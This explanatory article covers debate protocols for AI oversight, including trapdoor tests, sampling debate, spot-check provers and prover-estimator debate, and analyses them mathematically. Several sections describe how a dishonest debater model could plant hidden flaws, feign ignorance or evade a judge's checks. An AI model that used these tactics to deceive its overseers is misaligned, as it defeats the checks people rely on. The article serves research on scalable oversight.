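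The same is true of another of their rules. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't know physics can't tell which mistake to examine. The rules therefore let a debater give up a few points to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater that knows where the mistake is will regain those points when it reaches the mistake and wins. A dishonest debater that attacks a correct argument will keep losing points and find no mistake. Barnes described this to Filan as a way of using the debaters' knowledge of which mistake is real. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't have this knowledge, so it may lose points in every round and still end at a true leaf, just as a dishonest debater would.

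### Testing whether a debater can answer

An ignorant debater may be unable to say where its argument's flaw is, but it still makes a claim its opponent can test. By writing "no factor" beside each interval, it implies that it can tell whether an interval contains a factor. In their 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving propose testing this with a related question whose answer the honest debater secretly knows. They call such a question a trapdoor instance, after the cryptographic term for secret information that makes a hard problem easy.

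The protocol adds an option to the recursive debate in which the debaters expand only the disputed step:

1. The first debater writes out its argument, with a yes or a no for every question it says the model can settle.
2. The second debater either disputes one of these answers or makes up a related question, along with a secret that lets it work out the answer.
3. If the second debater makes up a question, it puts the question to a fresh copy of the first debater that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy says yes or no, the second debater may continue the debate with the new question in place of one from the argument. If the copy says "I don't know", the second debater must dispute an answer in the original argument.
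4. The first debater expands the disputed answer, and the recursive debate continues as usual.

The argument that 8,051 is prime illustrates this, if we pretend numbers this size are too hard to factor. The honest debater can't say which of the eight intervals contains a factor, so it picks two primes of its own, 67 and 113, and multiplies them to get 7,571. It then asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether any number from 57 to 67 divides 7,571.

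The copy can't tell, but it says no, as the dishonest debater did about every interval for 8,051. The honest debater continues with this question, so its opponent has to claim that none of the eleven numbers from 57 to 67 divides 7,571. The honest debater points to 67, and the judge divides 7,571 by 67 and gets exactly 113. The honest debater has won without finding a factor of 8,051, by showing that its opponent claims to answer questions it can't.

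This test reverses the roles in the planted-flaw example. The honest debater now multiplies two primes that the dishonest debater can't find.

### When the honest debater can set a trap

Brown-Cohen and Irving give two conditions for the method to work:

- The second debater can generate trapdoor instances, meaning questions that the model can't answer, each with a witness that lets the second debater answer it efficiently.
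- The first debater can't distinguish these questions from the ones that really come up in the debate.

Factoring can meet both conditions. Multiplying two primes is easy, and the product reveals nothing useful about them to a debater that can't factor it. But the honest debater has to choose its primes the same way as whoever made the original number. If N is the product of two 1,024-bit primes and the test numbers are products of much shorter and longer ones, the copy may notice the difference. It can then say "I don't know" about the test numbers and answer confidently only about numbers like N.

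Their first counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a string of bits into a shorter string that looks random. Computing the output is quick, but finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible. Suppose the function takes two 256-bit strings, x and w, and returns 256 bits. The problem is to find, for a given x, a w that makes every output bit zero. Bitcoin miners solve a much easier version in which only some of the bits must be zero. If the function behaves like a random one, a suitable w exists for about 63% of strings x, but no one can feasibly work out which ones.

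To set a trap here, the honest debater needs an x for which it already knows a suitable w. It can't pick a random x and search for w, because that is the original problem, and if it picked w first, it would have to search for x. Finding even one pair that gives all zeros would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so the first condition fails.

The trap becomes easy to set if the problem also specifies an output y, along with x, and asks for a w such that hashing x and w together gives y. The honest debater picks x and w at random, runs the hash function on them once, and uses the result as y. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell this y from a random string, so the question looks like any other of its kind.

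Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the second problem has a trapdoor because the honest debater is free to choose the output. The same freedom explains some standard ways of planting a solution. For example, someone can choose a work rota first and then write rules that it obeys. Someone can also hide a group of mutual acquaintances in a large social network by picking the members and then adding the missing links between them.

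For an arbitrary problem, though, it is unclear how to choose a solution first and still end up with questions like those in the debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a condition that would guarantee a way to do this. It requires every problem to come up as often as its reverse, to within a polynomial factor. A problem's reverse is the one whose checking program accepts exactly the candidates that the original program rejects. The honest debater could then pick any candidate and run the check. If the check accepted the candidate, the debater would ask the original question, and otherwise it would ask the reversed one, so it would already have a solution to whichever question it asked.

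This condition is unreasonable because reversing a problem can make it much harder. Suppose the question is whether there is a route between two towns that uses at most ten roads and visits no town twice. A computer can answer this quickly, even on a very large map, by finding the shortest route. The reversed question is whether there is a route that uses more than ten roads and still visits no town twice. When the number of roads is part of the input, this is the longest-path problem, which is NP-hard. A first debater that could answer every question about short routes would therefore also face questions about long ones that it never claimed it could answer.

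Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't know exactly which problems the trapdoor method could handle. They asked for better counterexamples, such as a problem that people would naturally split into hard subproblems that have no trapdoors. They also suggested that a protocol might use the distribution of questions in a model's training data.

### Answering "I don't know"

A reader of the post objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The rules don't penalize the first debater for this. The second debater has to return to the original argument, where it still can't find the false step.

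The reader imagined a first debater that knows the factors of N. If it chose p and q itself, it can recognize N among the honest debater's test numbers, however carefully those were chosen, because N is the only one whose factors it knows. It can then give definite answers about N, lying only about the interval that contains the factor, and truthfully answer "I don't know" for every other number. A debater that planted the flaw can therefore defeat the trapdoor test even though both sides sampled their primes in the same way.

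According to the reply, something was indeed missing. Counting "I don't know" against the first debater would require showing that the test questions are related in difficulty to the original ones. Repeated failures on the test questions would then be evidence that the debater couldn't reliably answer the original ones either. But, again according to the reply, nobody knew how to state such a similarity assumption formally in a way likely to be useful.

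Without this assumption, penalizing "I don't know" could also make an honest debater lose. An honest debater that had multiplied two primes could correctly answer every question about the factors of their product but be unable to answer the same questions about any other product of that size. Its failures on the test numbers would not show whether its original answers were right.

The reply also mentioned a different, then-unpublished protocol with better properties. A year later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator protocol, which also relies on limits to what a debater can tell apart but doesn't require the honest side to make up questions with secret answers.

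## How many steps must be checked to hit a flaw

A debater who can't tell which step of an argument is false can still pick one at random. The chance of picking a false step depends on how many steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. It is one in eight for the argument that 8,051 is prime. It is at least one in four when a conclusion needs the support of a majority of the papers and a debater falsely claims two-thirds. Li and colleagues calculate this chance for any aggregation rule and build a debate protocol on it. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better.

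### Hiding and searching

Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66. A sensitive block is a set of answers such that reversing all of them, and no others, would reverse the conclusion. Here any 17 of the 66 answers form a sensitive block, but no 16 of them do.

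In any argument for a false conclusion, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, because reversing them makes every answer right and flips the aggregation rule's output to the correct conclusion.

Finding a flaw therefore resembles a game between two players who can both see the stated answers. The hider chooses a sensitive block to be wrong. The searcher doesn't see this choice and checks one answer, winning if it belongs to the block. Both players may choose at random, and each has to solve a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under linear constraints:

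- **Hider:** give each sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0. Make the total of these weights as large as possible, while ensuring that for every answer the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.
- **Searcher:** give each answer i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0. Make the total as small as possible, while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The hider's largest total is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Dividing the hider's weights by ρ turns them into probabilities, and each answer then has at most a 1/ρ chance of being wrong. The searcher's linear program is the dual of the hider's, so by strong duality its smallest total is also ρ. If the searcher checks answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of checking an answer in the block, whichever block the hider chose.

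With 66 papers in favour, the searcher gives each a weight of 1/17, so any 17 of them add up to 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. The table compares this with other cases.

| Rule | Stated answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All n must be true | All n true | n |
| All n must be true | One false, the rest true | 1 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 |
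| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 99 true | 99/50 ≈ 2 |

When the conclusion requires all n subclaims to be true and the debater says they are, each answer is a sensitive block by itself. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, for a total of n. Each of the 50 supportive papers in a majority of one also needs a weight of 1, for the same reason. In the second row, the debater says the conclusion is false and names one false subclaim. That subclaim is the only sensitive block, so one check is enough.

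The searcher's weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the claim about the 66 papers also requires that nobody removed unfavourable papers from the list. A false answer about this could overturn the conclusion by itself, so the answer gets a weight of 1, while each supportive paper still gets 1/17. The total weight rises only to about 4.9, so the searcher checks the list about 20% of the time. Picking evenly among the 100 answers would expose a doctored list only 1% of the time.

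These ideas come from query complexity, the study of how many parts of an input an algorithm must look up. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing sensitive blocks and hitting them. With whole-number weights, the searcher's program gives the number of answers someone must check to be certain of the conclusion. For the 66 papers, that number is 50, because being certain requires confirming a majority. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) discusses a closely related measure, randomized certificate complexity, the expected number of queries a verifier needs when it may choose them at random.

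### The same number as a limit on errors

The prover-estimator protocol, which asks one debater for probabilities, depends on a condition called stability. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

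The equivalence follows from the hider's program. A random pattern of errors is a random choice of block, and the program finds the pattern most likely to overturn the conclusion for a given chance of error in each answer. The hider can keep each answer's chance of being wrong as low as 1/ρ and still overturn the conclusion every time.

The chance that many papers are wrong depends heavily on whether their errors are correlated. If each of the 66 papers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 17 or more were wrong would be less than one in a million. But many papers may rely on the same faulty dataset. If we don't know how their errors are related, the chance could be as high as 19%.

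An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Li and Xun, who also wrote the sensitive-debate paper with a fourth person, found and corrected it. The corrected version, dated July 2026, instead limits the overall chance of error in each subclaim.

### A debate that samples

In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, everyone agrees in advance on a limit ρ and a depth d. The first debater states an answer to the question, and the debate then repeats the first three steps below until it reaches a leaf:

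1. The first debater splits the disputed claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into the one it is defending, it loses.
2. The second debater solves the searcher's program for the stated answers. If the total weight is more than ρ, the first debater loses for making too sensitive an argument.
3. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and the first debater must defend its answer to that subclaim.
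4. After d splits, the judge checks the leaf with one query. The first debater wins if its answer there is right.

If the first debater's original answer is wrong, the debater loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose the first debater is defending a wrong answer at some level and passes the checks in steps 1 and 2. Its wrong answers to the subclaims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the answers add up to at most ρ. The second debater therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and the first debater must defend it at the next level. This happens at all d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and the judge then finds a false leaf. If the first debater fails an earlier check, it loses sooner.

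The second debater needs only the aggregation rule and its opponent's stated answers, so it can follow this strategy even against an obfuscated argument, without deciding whether any subclaim is true. It does have to solve the linear program, which can be large. A majority vote among 99 papers has 2⁹⁸ sensitive blocks, and each one adds a constraint. One division solves that case because the rule treats all papers alike, but an irregular rule with many subclaims could make the program much harder to solve.

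An honest first debater always wins if it can find a tree whose splits are all within the limit and can correctly answer every subclaim in that tree. When it can do both, any loss shows that the original answer was wrong, so the judge can run the debate many times and reject the answer if the first debater loses even once.

Suppose every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the limit is 4 and there are three levels. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves, but the judge checks only one per run. Each run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, so the chance of missing it n times in a row is at most (63/64)ⁿ. About 190 checks are therefore enough to reduce the chance of missing a false answer to about 5%.

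| Levels | Leaves in the full tree | Minimum chance of a catch per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1/64 | about 190 |
| 6 | about 9.4 × 10¹¹ | 1/4,096 | about 12,300 |
| 10 | about 9.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1/1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

This small number of checks is enough because the limit forces a false argument to contain many flaws. Under a majority rule with 99 papers, a limit of 4 means the debater must claim that at least 66 of them are in favour. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the subclaims the debater calls true must be false, and each of those must rest on at least 17 more false ones. Three levels down, at least 17³, or 4,913, leaves are false.

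The number of checks still grows exponentially with depth. If the depth is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, ρᵈ grows only polynomially with that length, but three million human checks would be too many for most purposes. The low chance of catching a flaw also makes training harder, because with three levels, a model that gives a false answer might win 63 runs out of 64, and a single run would provide very little training signal. Raising the limit ρ admits more arguments but lowers the chance of a catch further. Li and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between sensitivity and the computation needed for checking.

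### Why a cleverer search gains little

Li and colleagues prove that a searcher who studies the whole tree and chooses each query based on the earlier answers saves at most a constant factor. Their proof starts with a "light sensitive block."

Suppose the searcher checks answer i with probability pᵢ, where the pᵢ add up to 1. Let the hider choose a sensitive block at random, using its best weights. Each answer then has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in the block, so the sum of pᵢ over the block is at most 1/ρ on average. At least one block has a sum no greater than this average. So for any search plan, there is a sensitive block that the searcher hits with probability at most 1/ρ.

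The hider can repeat this down the tree. At the top, it adds up the searcher's probability on the leaves under each subclaim and picks a light block of subclaims. It then picks a light block under each of those subclaims, and so on down to the leaves. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the chosen leaves hold at most 1/ρᵈ of the searcher's probability. Reversing the answers at those leaves reverses the conclusion.

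A checker that makes m queries therefore has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of hitting this set. Until it does, it receives the same answers as it would for a correct argument. So a checker that gives the right verdict at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, must make at least 0.9ρᵈ queries. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 58 queries, compared with about 190 for the protocol.

The proof treats the judge and an honest second debater as a single searcher. The searcher sees the entire tree and can question the first debater as much as it likes, but its queries are limited. Even if it is certain that the conclusion is false, it has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of querying a false leaf when the errors are in the hider's set, because nothing it sees before querying one depends on where the errors are.

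The theorem assumes that each leaf contains a different question and that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. The hider can then reverse any set of answers without affecting the rest.

Arithmetic fixes every answer in the factoring argument, so the lower bound doesn't rule out a fast way to find the factor.

### Proofs in which every step counts

Sampling saves no work when every step has to be right. If a claim splits into q subclaims that must all be true, ρ = q, so ρᵈ = qᵈ, the number of leaves. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a proof of about a million lines as a tree that splits in half at each of 20 levels, with a claim at each split that both halves are correct. If one line is false, each run has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three million runs, so reading the whole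 proof would be quicker.

Setting a lower limit on ρ doesn't help, because the first debater would then lose even with a correct proof of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant problems fall into two groups. Some would need exact reasoning, as in mathematics, and debaters could supply proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. Others would rest on noisy evidence, with enough of it to make the conclusion stable.

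Some important claims don't fit easily into either group. The claim "No part of this program contains a backdoor" is false if even one part contains one, but there may be no formal definition of a backdoor for Lean to check, so a person may have to judge whether an odd piece of code is malicious.

### Spreading one error everywhere

For purely mathematical claims, a debater can rewrite the proof so that one false step causes errors almost everywhere. Arora, Safra and others developed this idea in the early 1990s in work on probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs. According to the PCP theorem, anyone with an ordinary proof of an NP statement can rewrite it in polynomial time so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any supposed proof of a false statement fails with at least a fixed probability.

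Many constructions use polynomials to spread an error over many positions. Suppose part of a proof consists of the values 1, 2 and 3, and a dishonest debater changes the 2 to a 4. The two lists differ in one place, so a random check finds the difference one time in three. If each debater extends its list with the simplest polynomial that fits it, the first list follows y = x and continues 4, 5, 6. The second follows y = −2x² + 9x − 6 and continues −2, −11, −24. The polynomials agree only at 1 and 3, so a check at almost any point reveals the difference.

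The same happens with longer lists. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points. If a debater encodes 1,000 values as a polynomial of degree at most 999 and extends it to a million points, changing one value changes more than 99.9% of the entries. In practice, the arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, to keep the numbers from growing.

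The checker has no correct copy to compare the table with, so it samples entries to see whether they are consistent with some low-degree polynomial. The rules that connect one step of the proof to the next also become equations between polynomials. Such an equation either holds at every point or fails at nearly all of them, so the checker can test it at a few random points.

Writing a proof this way takes at least as much work as writing it normally, so the method doesn't help against the argument about RSA-2048, which is far too long to write out. The method helps when the debater can produce the whole proof but the judge can't read it.

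### What encoding cannot do for human judgement

Encoding a proof doesn't reveal whether the human answers in it are genuine. Suppose a computation relies on a person's answers to 1,000 questions, and the dishonest debater records one answer incorrectly. The debater then does the rest of the computation correctly using the false answer and encodes the transcript. Every equation holds, because an honest debater would have written the same transcript if the person had given that answer. To find the error, the judge has to ask the person that question.

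Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, study computations that query a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and repeats its answer if asked again. They prove that, for these computations, no general method lets a single prover convince a checker who does far less work than the computation itself, even if the two can exchange messages and the prover has limited computing power.

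*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) explains the hard case, which uses a huge table of random bits. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. Even if the prover names the row, the checker can't tell an all-zero row from one with a single 1 until it reads that 1. Here again, every answer must be right for the claim to be true.

A result "relativizes" if it remains true whenever everyone has access to the same oracle. The 2018 theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes, because its proof only needs two opponents who take turns. Another theorem shows that a single prover can also reach PSPACE, but its proof turns the computation into polynomials, and the result fails for some oracles. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that only relativizing results are relevant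 to AI safety.

The polynomial method would require a person to answer questions that don't exist. Suppose someone numbers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and fits a polynomial to a person's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The checker may need the polynomial's value at 5,000, where there is no question to ask. That value depends on the answers to the 1,000 questions, so computing it could mean asking all of them. This problem doesn't arise with a mathematical formula, because the checker can substitute any number into it.

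### One prover and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues look for cases in which a single prover is enough despite this limit. They dislike debate's assumptions that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. In their first case, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. When one answer determines the next question, an early error may change everything after it. Under their definition, the computation continues from the error, and only the answers that someone altered directly count as wrong.

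In their simplest protocol for this case, the prover carries out the computation and lists every question with its answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing any entry later. It then uses Joe Kilian's 1992 method to prove that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and asks the oracle those questions.

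If ε is 1%, the checker makes 200 queries, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a billion. When more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is at most about 13%. When 1% or fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. The fingerprint and Kilian's method are secure only against provers with limited computing power. A second protocol also works against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more queries, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in which the questions depend on earlier answers.

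This is closely related to the search that Li and colleagues use. If a computation is ε-robust, giving every answer the same weight shows that its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. The three-level tree of majority votes tolerates any 4,912 wrong leaves, about half a percent of the total, so it needs about 400 spot checks. But equal weights give a loose bound when one answer matters much more than the rest. The claim about 99 papers and an honest list has a fractional block sensitivity of only about 4.9, yet it isn't even 1%-robust, because a doctored list is one wrong answer in 100. The prover must also write out a computation that both sides specified in advance, whereas the debaters in the sampling debate build only the branch they visit.

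Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. Yet their opening example is a claim that every passage in a long legal contract is correct, which a single bad passage would make false. With 1,000 passages, ε would have to be below 1/1,000, and the protocol would require more than 2,000 checks. The judge could make fewer checks by accepting a weaker claim, such as that at least 99% of the passages are correct, but a contract with ten bad passages would satisfy it.

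Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional human mistakes, but a wrong verdict can still depend on very few wrong answers. If five people judge each of the 1,000 passages, changing three of the 5,000 answers, all about one passage, can still reverse the verdict. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each passage. Redundancy helps more when other passages or lines of evidence can make up for an error. Chen and colleagues list two open problems, which are formalizing redundancy and testing whether realistic tasks are robust at all.

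### Oracles with more structure

The second case in *How to Avoid Debate* requires only one query and makes no assumption about the computation, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that anyone can evaluate at any point in a finite field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The checker picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

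If even one recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's true answers to G. For a computation with a million queries and an oracle of degree 100, the two polynomials can agree at no more than about 10⁸ points. A field with 2¹²⁸ elements has more than 10³⁸ points, so a check at a random point almost certainly detects the error.

Databases can be put in this form, since someone who holds all the entries can calculate the polynomial's value anywhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model could then prove what it found in a fixed copy of the web. The method doesn't extend to human judgement, because nobody holds a complete list of what a person would say to every possible question. Chen and colleagues hope future work can cover a broader class of oracles that a simple model could learn.

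Chiesa and colleagues instead propose that the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover then shows that every answer it used has a valid signature, so the checker can verify any computation without questioning the oracle again. The method requires secure cryptography and a trustworthy signer, but not an honest opponent or a robust computation. It could suit a laboratory that signs its test results.

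It saves much less when the oracle is a person, because the person has to answer every query in the computation and sign each answer. In most debate protocols, the debaters predict these answers and the judge supplies only a few. A trusted machine could sign a model's predictions, or the prover could treat the model as part of the computation and prove that it ran correctly. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing proof systems that cover the outputs of large language models. Such a proof would show what the model answered, but the judge would still need another reason to believe a person would have agreed.

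## Judging an argument without locating its flaw

A debater who checks steps at random wins only by checking a false one. If an argument needs ten subclaims to be true and exactly one is false, a single random check finds it one time in ten. In prover-estimator debate, the second debater assigns probabilities to the subclaims and doesn't have to find the false one. The first debater earns a reward only by pointing to a probability that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025, and in July 2026 they released a version that corrects an error in its main theorem.

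In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that summarizes the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and perhaps the person who wrote it can't either. The reviewer can still estimate how likely each part is to work.

### One round

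The first debater, the prover, defends its answer with subclaims. The second, the estimator, only gives probabilities. At the start, the prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover gets a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.

Each round then begins with a claim and the estimator's probability for it, p.

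1. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible pattern of true and false answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one pattern according to these probabilities. Applying the aggregation rule to it gives a result m, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
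5. The prover receives s × a × (m − p), where s is the stake for the round and a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's overall probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.

The random draw tests whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its old one. If they do, m equals p on average, so the prover gains nothing whichever direction it named. After the last split, the judge rules on the chosen subclaim, and that answer replaces m. The stake grows by a factor of ρ, the stability limit, in every round and reaches 1 when the judge answers.

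In earlier protocols, the second debater chose which subclaim to dispute, so it had to know where the flaw was. In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses, and it has to name both an estimate and the direction in which it is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't do this, and the estimator wins.

### Ten subclaims and one unknown false one

Suppose a dishonest prover argues that a hard-to-factor number is prime. The argument is like the one about 8,051, but it uses ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one interval does contain a factor, and neither has any idea which.

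The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It also assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the ten subclaims being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every draw therefore includes a false subclaim, which makes the main claim false. This agrees with the probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing from this check.

But the estimator can't treat the ten subclaims as independent. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the draw would make the main claim true about 35% of the time, and a prover that had called the estimate of 0 "too low" would earn 35% of the stake on average.

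Next the prover picks a subclaim, say the seventh, for which the estimate is 90%. Suppose the judge can check directly whether it is true. If it is true, the estimate was too low by 0.1, and if it is false, the estimate was too high by 0.9. A prover that says "too low" without knowing anything gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of 0. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so it also averages 0.

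| What the prover knows | What it says about the subclaim it picks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which subclaim is false | "Too low" | 0 |
| Nothing about which subclaim is false | "Too high" | 0 |
| One subclaim that is true | "Too low", about that one | 0.1 |
| The subclaim that is false | "Too high", about that one | 0.9 |

The prover could split the seventh subclaim into ten more instead of letting the judge settle it. The estimator would spread its 10% doubt over the new subclaims, giving each a 1% chance of being false. If the prover still knew nothing about where the factor was, its average reward would again be 0, however many times it split a subclaim this way.

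### What an honest prover can earn

The rewards favour honesty only if an honest prover scores above 0. Suppose the claim is that a majority of 99 papers support some conclusion. 66 of them do, and the honest prover knows which, but the estimator wrongly gives the claim a probability of 0.

To stay consistent, the estimator can only consider patterns in which at least 17 of the 66 papers are wrong. It must therefore give at least one of the 66 a chance of 74% or less of supporting the conclusion, although that paper does support it. The prover picks that paper, says "too low" and earns at least 26% of the next stake.

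The estimator could try to hide its lie by spreading it over many levels. With ρ = 4, its largest error can shrink by at most a factor of four per level, while the stake grows by the same factor. After three levels, its estimate for some leaf is still off by at least 1/64, and the judge's answer there has a stake of 1. Lying about the main claim saved the estimator only the starting reward of 1/256, so it loses at least four times as much as it saved.

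### The theorem and what the estimator costs

The corrected theorem has two parts, for a tree with d levels:

- **Completeness:** Suppose a prover can answer every subclaim in its tree on all but a fraction γ of questions, and the tree is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest prover has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
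- **Soundness:** For any prover strategy and any η > 0, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator is a circuit of size O(q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits, and each gate may query the prover's strategy.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/256. If η is a tenth of that, a prover that is right on 80% of questions has an average reward below 0.9/256. Being right more often therefore increases the prover's reward, but only if η is small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. But halving η quadruples the bound on the estimator's size.

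The number of subclaims per split affects the computation required far more. With q subclaims there are 2ᑫ possible patterns of answers, which is four for two subclaims and 1,024 for ten, and the estimator has to give each pattern a probability. The proof multiplies by this number three times, which gives a factor of 2³ᑫ.

| Subclaims per split (q) | q·2³ᑫ | Compared with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 1 |
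| 5 | 163,840 | 1,280 |
| 10 | about 10.7 billion | about 84 million |
| 99 | about 2.5 × 10⁹¹ | about 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

For a question of 1,000 bits, with ten subclaims per split and the other figures above, the proof gives an upper bound of about 6 × 10²⁰ gates, ignoring constant factors. A smaller estimator may well be enough. The proof also covers only splits into a few subclaims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues require q to stay fixed as questions get longer. This restriction is awkward because a step needs several subclaims before some of them can make up for errors in others. Taking the majority of 99 papers is a comfortably stable step, but the bound for it is too large to be useful.

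### Probabilities that pass for the truth

The estimator usually can't compute the right answers to the subclaims, so the soundness proof requires only that the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020).

Weather forecasts illustrate outcome indistinguishability. Suppose one list pairs each of a forecaster's daily forecasts for a year with the weather that followed, and a second list pairs the same forecasts with weather drawn at random from the probabilities they gave. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a group of testers if no tester in the group can tell the two lists apart. The forecaster can pass this test even if unsure about every day.

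More precisely, let x be a question, g(x) the true answers to its subclaims, and h(x) the estimator's probabilities for them. A test f takes the question, a list of answers and the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator passes if, for every test in the group, the average of f with the true answers differs by less than δ from the average of f with answers drawn from h(x). Both averages run over the questions that come up in the debates.

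Outcome indistinguishability came out of research on algorithmic fairness, according to *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022). Researchers wanted a predictor to be accurate, or well calibrated, for every group in a large collection of overlapping groups of people, and they needed a way to check all the groups at once. Dwork and colleagues define four versions that give the tests increasing access to the predictor, up to its full code. In the debate proof, a test has access to the estimator's probabilities for the question at hand.

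The tests in the debate proof are all the calculations that take only a few queries to the prover's strategy and a little arithmetic. The prover's reward in a round is one of them, so if the prover could gain much on average from the estimator's errors, its reward would be a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth. The proof uses this argument twice in each round, once for the new probabilities and once for the estimate carried over from the previous round. The starting reward adds one more δ, so the prover's total gain from errors is at most (2d + 1)δ.

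Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator by repeated correction. They start with any set of probabilities and look for a test that distinguishes them from the truth by at least δ. They then shift the probabilities in the direction that test indicates, move them to the nearest valid distribution and look for another test. This is online gradient descent, a standard learning method whose known limit on total error implies that the corrections stop after at most 9·2ᑫ/δ² steps. For δ = 1%, that is 360,000 corrections with two subclaims and about 92 million with ten. The finished estimator applies all the corrections in turn and queries the prover's strategy for each.

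Nobody can run this procedure, because checking whether a test succeeds requires comparing the estimates with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a small estimator exists without giving any practical way to find it. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training produces an estimator about as good, when its only information about the truth comes from the judge's answers at the leaves.

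### When the prover knows where its flaw is

The honest debater has trouble with planted flaws in the trapdoor test because a prover that chose the primes can recognize its own number. Here the estimator can exploit that knowledge.

Suppose the prover multiplied the two primes and knows which interval contains a factor. It always picks an empty interval, says the estimator's 90% is too low and collects 0.1. Over many such questions, a test can detect that the intervals it picks are always empty, although the estimator keeps assigning them 90%. The corrected estimator runs the prover's strategy to see which interval it would pick and gives that one a probability close to 100%, so the prover can no longer gain by picking it. If the prover switches to picking the false subclaim and saying "too high", the estimator can learn to lower that estimate in the same way.

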